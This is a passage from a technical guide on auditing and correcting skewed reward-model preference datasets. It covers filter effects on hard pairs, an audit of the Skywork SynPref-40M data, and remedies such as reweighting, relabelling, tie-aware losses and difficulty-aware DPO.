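Excluding pairs with no preference, the filter raises label accuracy from 86.5% to 96.5%. But it also reduces the share of hard pairs from 20% to 11.7%, whereas a filter that kept all the correctly labelled pairs and only those would have reduced it to 15.5%. Of the 60,000 hard pairs the filter dropped, about 33,000 (±3,000) had correct labels. It kept only 28,000 correctly labelled hard pairs, so it dropped more than half of the hard pairs that had correct labels.

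The plot of length difference suggests that the skew arises because both reward models score longer responses higher. Among hard pairs, the filter kept 53% of those with a longer chosen response and 27% of those with a shorter one.

The developer then trains on three sets of 343,000 pairs and tests each model on 1,000 pairs per group.

| Training set | Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted by the pool's mix |
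|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 96.0% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 85.6% |
| Random | 93.5% | 80.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Random, matched in difficulty | 94.0% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 84.1% |

Filtering improves results by 1.2 points on average but worsens them by 5.5 points on hard pairs, more than twice the margin of error. A developer who looked only at the average would release the dataset. Having fewer hard pairs accounts for 2.0 points of the loss, though that part could be chance. The other 3.5 points are the gap between the filtered set and the matched set, which has just as many hard pairs and noisier labels. The filter must therefore have kept the wrong hard pairs, mostly those its two models could already judge.

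This dataset fails the audit for any use that depends on close judgement, such as training a strong policy. Giving the remaining hard pairs more weight wouldn't fix it, because the short correct answers are mostly gone. The dataset would be good enough for filtering out obviously bad chat responses.

### How far SynPref-40M has been audited

Liu and colleagues did part of the fourth step for their Skywork dataset. In the human checks mentioned earlier, they used random samples of kept and flipped pairs to compare six filters.

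| Filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from Stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

This is good evidence that the pipeline's filter labels pairs more accurately than the older models would. Combining the two older models did not help, as expected if they share most of their errors. The final filter relied mostly on the gold model.

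Liu and colleagues also conclude that the filter reduces systematic bias, but the figures can't support that without a split by difficulty. If hard pairs made up a tenth of the kept data, agreement of 50% on those and 90% on the rest would also average 86%. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs checked or mention a "no preference" option. If the reviewers followed the same guidelines as the annotators behind the gold labels, they would also tend to miss what those annotators missed.

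The paper's limitations section is more cautious. It describes the gains from relabelled discarded data as purely empirical and says the team lacked the budget to check that data rigorously, though it may contain noisy or unrepresentative preferences. The two passages are compatible if the 92% comes from a limited sample, but a reader who saw only the table would think the flipped labels were better tested than they are.

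The paper omits the third step. It reports composition figures (73.8% low in controversy, 74.8% objective, over 95% in English and about 2.5% in Chinese), but not the same figures for the filtered set. The subjective share might fall by only about one percentage point, and detecting a change that small reliably takes about 29,000 pairs from each set, or more if some of the objectivity labels are wrong. Language models could do the labelling.

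The experiments with uncurated data partly cover the fifth step. In the first-round comparison, the curated sets gave better results than the uncurated set despite being smaller, which supports the filter. But the team reported only average benchmark scores and had no control matched for difficulty.

The evidence for the last step comes from a private set of human-labelled pairs and from RM-Bench. On the private set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, but these results are again not split by difficulty. RM-Bench does split its results by difficulty.

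| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier leader, 70 billion parameters | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The Llama model's scores are evidence against one kind of severe damage, a growing dependence on attractive style. But the dataset doesn't guarantee this result, since the smallest model trained on the same 26 million pairs drops 35.5 points from easy to hard, almost as much as the earlier leader.

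RM-Bench doesn't test the close pairs that a filter is most likely to remove. Its hard comparisons contain the same factual errors as its easy ones, so one response is always clearly worse once the reader notices the mistake. A model could do well on all of them and still be unable to pick the slightly better of two sound answers.

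## Correcting a skewed dataset

An audit can show that a filter removed correctly labeled hard pairs, kept hard pairs with wrong labels, kept ambiguous pairs, or left too few pairs from some language or group. Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. For example, the easiest fix is to give more weight to the hard pairs that remain, but this also gives more weight to any wrong labels among them.

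### Weighting by retention rate

To restore a group's share of the data, a developer can weight each surviving pair by one divided by the group's retention rate. The developer then multiplies each pair's loss by its weight or uses the weight to set how often the pair appears in training. In the invented pool used earlier, the filter kept 92% of easy pairs and 54% of hard ones, so an easy pair gets a weight of about 1.09 and a hard pair about 1.85. The filter cut 20,000 hard pairs to 10,800, but with weighting they count as 20,000 again and make up 20% of the data, as they did before filtering.

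Wrong labels get the same weight as right ones, so they make up 22% of the hard pairs both before weighting (2,400 of 10,800) and after (about 4,440 of 20,000). Because hard pairs are the noisiest group, raising their share lowers the label accuracy of the whole set from 95.7% to 94.2%.

Weighting also assumes that the surviving pairs are a random sample of their group, but a consistency filter keeps the pairs its model can judge. In the worked audit, the filter kept 53% of hard pairs with a longer chosen response and 27% of those with a shorter one. Weights of 1.89 and 3.70, respectively, would restore the original length balance, but the remaining short correct answers would still be the ones the filter's models could most easily recognise.

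Large weights make training depend on a few pairs. A standard measure of the effective number of pairs is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each pair's weight. Weighting the invented pool lowers the effective number only from 78,250 to about 74,900. But if a language has 200 pairs in a set of 100,000, and the developer weights each by 25 to raise the language's share to about 5%, the effective number for the whole set drops to about 49,000. Each wrong label in that language then counts as much as 25 wrong labels in the rest of the set.

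### Separate thresholds for hard pairs

If the filter dropped many correctly labelled hard pairs, the developer can loosen it for hard pairs only. The worked audit shows when this helps. The table uses the information formula and counts a label on a no-preference pair as half right and half wrong, so a group of $N$ pairs with $R$ right and $W$ wrong labels carries as much information as $(R-W)^2/N$ clean pairs.

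| Group | Worth of the kept pairs | Worth with the dropped pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 193,500 | 157,500 |
| Medium | 65,600 | 53,400 |
| Hard | 13,500 | 19,000 |

Most of the dropped easy pairs have wrong labels, so restoring them would do harm. Restoring the dropped hard pairs would raise that group's worth by 41%, even though its share of wrong labels would rise from 12% to 17%. The developer should therefore keep the filter for easy and medium pairs, and drop hard pairs only when both reward models strongly contradict the label. As in the audit, a judge that is not part of the filter has to sort the pairs by difficulty.

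A quota instead fixes how many pairs to keep from each group. Filling the quota with the highest-margin pairs would select the easiest of the hard pairs, so it is safer to draw at random from the pairs above a low margin threshold. Quotas can also add label noise. In the invented pool, 39% of the labels on the 9,200 dropped hard pairs are wrong. Restoring them all would nearly double the hard group but lower its worth from 3,330 to 3,200.

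### Human labels where models disagree

Annotators can recover correctly labeled hard pairs without restoring the wrong labels, but they can check only a small part of a large pool. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a way to choose that part. They had GPT-4o label every pair in HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries, trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by margin. They kept the pairs with high margins, flipped the labels of those with the most negative margins and sent annotators the pairs whose margins were just above those. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process.

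With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. On TL;DR, human labels on 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a label on a random pair on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The team also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many pairs with middling margins. In a test that started from a weaker model's labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 87.7% with these two steps and 75.8% without them.

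For the "human" labels in this experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the datasets' original labels, flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and 20% of TL;DR labels that it contradicted, and treated the result as the truth. This removed many of the labels that are hardest for a reward model to learn, and the method sends pairs like these to human annotators. Real annotators would probably label them more noisily, so the gains are likely to be smaller in practice.

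Earlier work found no clear gain from choosing uncertain pairs. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), a small reward model repeatedly selected the most informative of 16 random pairs until it had 4,096 labels, but it did not significantly outperform a model trained on random pairs. The paper notes that some pairs are uncertain because people's own answers vary, and labels on those pairs are less useful for training. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend labelling a varied set of pairs with moderate reward differences, which avoids both near-ties and obvious cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the choice of annotator matters too. For example, a pair of programs should go to someone who can program.

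Stronger models can handle some disputed pairs before people see them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a cheap judge's verdict only when the judge is confident, and otherwise asks a stronger one. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while covering almost 80% of the comparisons. The rest could go to annotators. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. On other kinds of annotation, this cut costs by 78.5% while keeping errors under a chosen limit. An overall limit can hide a high error rate in a small group, so a developer should calibrate the method separately on hard pairs.

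Sending only low-confidence pairs to people also misses confident mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on labels from either people or language models. Confidence was above 0.90 in 2–14% of the errors made by classifiers trained on human labels, and in 11–39% of the errors made by those trained on model labels. Annotators should therefore check some high-confidence pairs.

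### Relabelling the hard pairs

If many labels on the surviving hard pairs are wrong, the developer needs better labels before adding weight or quotas. Suppose relabelling is right 90% of the time and costs $0.50 a pair. Relabelling the invented pool's 10,800 surviving hard pairs would cost $5,400 and raise their worth from 3,330 to about 6,900. Relabelling the 9,200 dropped hard pairs and adding them back would cost $4,600 and raise the hard pairs' total worth to about 8,900, because the dropped pairs had the worst labels.

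That comparison treats errors as random, which favours the dropped pairs. The wrong labels that survived are the ones that matched the filter model's predictions, so they may all introduce the same bias. Relabelling both sets would cost $10,000 and make the group worth 12,800.

A second rater with the same limits as the first may repeat the mistake. In the Skywork project, human labels clearly helped only when annotators could use search engines and language models. Liu and colleagues also found that language models were more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. Reviewers should therefore run tests on code, search for evidence on factual claims, and consult experts on specialised questions.

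Detailed criteria can also make a judge more accurate. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checklist for each question about an image. The judge scores every item three times, and the median is used. The checklists raised the average accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge on five preference benchmarks from 71.7% to 74.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%, but accuracy on one of the five fell from 70.7% to 69.1%.

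Yu and colleagues then used the scores to select training pairs for a policy. The policy's average score on three visual reasoning tests rose from 81.1% to 82.7%, while selecting pairs by a coarser outcome signal lowered it to 75.8%. A checklist written for each pair could also help with subtle errors in text, but this experiment trained a policy on images.

### Ambiguous pairs

More checking will not produce a correct label for an ambiguous pair. If several people voted on it, the developer can replace the single label with $q$, the share of votes for one response:

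$$L = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

If $q$ is the share of votes for one response and $m$ is that response's score minus the other's, the loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.10 for three votes out of four and 0 for an even split. Label smoothing, by contrast, applies the same uncertainty to every pair. Vote shares from a few people are imprecise, since three votes on an evenly divided question will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

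Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared vote shares with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and found mixed effects on accuracy. With MultiPref data and a 3-billion-parameter model, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% versus 71.7%), but vote shares gave higher accuracy on PPE's human votes (59.3% versus 57.1%).

Reward models trained on vote shares usually predicted more realistic probabilities than those trained on majority labels. On the same PPE test, the mean squared error of these probabilities was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. The two reward models performed about equally well at picking the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning, the policy trained against the majority-label model soon deteriorated because it exploited flaws in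 the reward.

Training an ordinary reward model on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's, does not teach it which pairs divide people. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in their study of diverging preferences, the model became less confident whether or not annotators agreed. On MultiPref, its average probability for the higher-scored response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where most called a tie. A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each response was better at spotting strongly divided pairs, with no loss of accuracy. It scored 0.615 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.438 for the ordinary model. That is still too weak for removing ambiguous pairs automatically.

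If annotators could choose "tie", the model can learn from that answer directly. A common extension of Bradley-Terry adds a constant $k$ greater than 1:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m-\log k), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1-\sigma(m-\log k)-\sigma(-m-\log k)$$

With $k = 5$, the probability of a tie is 67% at a margin of 0 and 19% at a margin of 3, so training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses this value in a reward model for generated video. It reports that the ordinary loss often gives tied pairs sizeable margins, while the loss that accounts for ties keeps them near zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits, but had no human-labelled data that included ties.

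If a pair has neither several votes nor a tie option, the developer can exclude it once reviewers find no preference. The release should then include the excluded pairs in a separate file, or at least their number by topic, language and reason for exclusion. Otherwise, later users can't tell whether the dataset lacks disagreement because people agreed or because the developer removed the disputed pairs.

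### Missing languages and groups

An under-represented language needs new pairs from people fluent in it. In the earlier example, suppose the developer buys 1,800 more labels at $0.50 each, for $900. The language then has 2,000 pairs, and a weight of 2.5 raises its share to about 5%. The effective size of the whole set is about 98,000, compared with 49,000 when 200 pairs carried a weight of 25. The new prompts should include local subjects as well as translations.

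When groups have different preferences, a developer also has to decide whose opinions to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a model's predictions of each person's preferences, then replace 20% of them with the person's actual choices. Their method favours comparisons where the prediction is probably wrong, people the predictions represent badly, and any group the developer marks as a priority. Policies trained on the result gained 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of real labels would have brought.

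Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people improved the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points, but that tenth used over a third of the budget and average accuracy fell. The choice among four settings changed the trained policies' results by at most 0.13 points, while using the method instead of picking comparisons at random improved them by at least 0.37. In this test, finding the wrong predictions mattered more than how the budget was divided between groups. However, the people were synthetic profiles, and real groups may differ more.

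### Softer treatment of easy and close pairs

Two studies from early 2026 keep all the pairs but change how a policy learns from some of them. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, work with models that answer questions about images. They found that ordinary DPO learned easy pairs too well and made the models worse at general tasks. To measure difficulty, they combined the gap between the two responses under CLIP, which matches text to images, with the gap in log-probability under the language model LLaVA. They convert the result into a number $b$ from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, and use it to multiply the DPO margin:

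$$L = -\log\sigma(bm), \qquad \text{gradient weight} = b\,\sigma(-bm)$$

This method down-weights easy pairs, as the paper claims, but only after the policy has begun to learn them. At a margin of 0, the easiest pairs get a weight of 1.0 and the hardest get 0.5. Above a margin of 0.88, the hardest pairs get more weight than the easiest, and at a margin of 2 the weights are 0.12 for the hardest and 0.04 for the easiest. The method therefore stops easy pairs from pushing the policy further and further from its starting point.

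Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on 180,000 pairs and compared their method with removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs. GQA and SeedBench test visual understanding, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | GQA | SeedBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 66.1 | 85.8 |
| DPO on all pairs | 45.3 | 57.7 | 84.3 |
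| Easiest 10% removed | 53.4 | 50.3 | 84.9 |
| Easiest 25% removed | 53.3 | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| Easiest 50% removed | 56.3 | 52.2 | 85.5 |
| DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 85.9 |

DA-DPO preserved much more general ability than removing easy examples did, though it remained below the untrained model on GQA and SeedBench. On another test, its hallucination rate was 28.0%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary DPO. The comparison with removal is less clear on a test of invented objects in captions, because the paper reports DA-DPO's error rate as both 37.7% and 39.7%, and removing the easiest quarter gave 38.3%.

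When the team divided the data into quarters by LLaVA's gap and trained on each alone, the hardest quarter gave the highest hallucination rate, 35.4%, compared with 30.5% to 32.4% for the others. They attribute this to noise, including pairs whose rejected answer was correct. The difficulty score uses signed gaps, so the pairs whose gaps most strongly contradict their labels count as the hardest. Developers should check those labels before giving such pairs more influence.

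*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes how a policy is trained on pairs whose responses have similar ratings. Its method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and trains on them in that order, using DPO until the gap falls below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the policy to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

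With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

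Both studies train policies, so a developer would need to test either idea on reward models. DA-DPO limits how far a policy drifts from its reference, but an ordinary reward model has no reference. Its multiplier would also reduce the score gap needed on easy pairs, whereas the adaptive margins in Llama 2's reward model increased it. MixDPO's last stage has no direct equivalent, because a reward model outputs a score and can't learn to imitate a response. A loss that allows ties may be the nearest substitute for pairs of almost equal quality. A fair test would be to train reward models on the same pairs with and without the change, then compare their accuracy on held-out hard pairs.

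### Choosing a remedy

When an audit finds several faults, relabelling should come before weighting, because weighting amplifies any remaining errors. The prices below assume $0.50 per human label.

| Fault | Remedy | Cost | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter dropped correct hard pairs | Loosen the threshold for that group; send disputed pairs to people | Almost nothing for the threshold; $500 per 1,000 human labels | Accuracy on held-out hard pairs rises, compared with an equal-sized set from the old filter |
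| Surviving hard labels are wrong | Relabel with tools or experts | $500 per 1,000 pairs, more for experts | A blind review of a new sample finds fewer wrong labels |
| Pairs are ambiguous | Use vote shares or a tie option, or exclude the pairs and record them | $2,500 per 1,000 pairs for five votes each; little for exclusion | Margins shrink on no-preference pairs while accuracy on clear pairs holds |
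| A language or group has too few pairs | Collect new pairs from its members | $500 per 1,000 labels, plus recruitment and new prompts | Accuracy rises on separate pairs from that language or group |
| Shares are wrong, but each group has enough representative pairs with good labels | Weight by inverse retention rate | No labels; a smaller effective dataset | Weighted shares match the pool, and accuracy rises in the group that gained weight |
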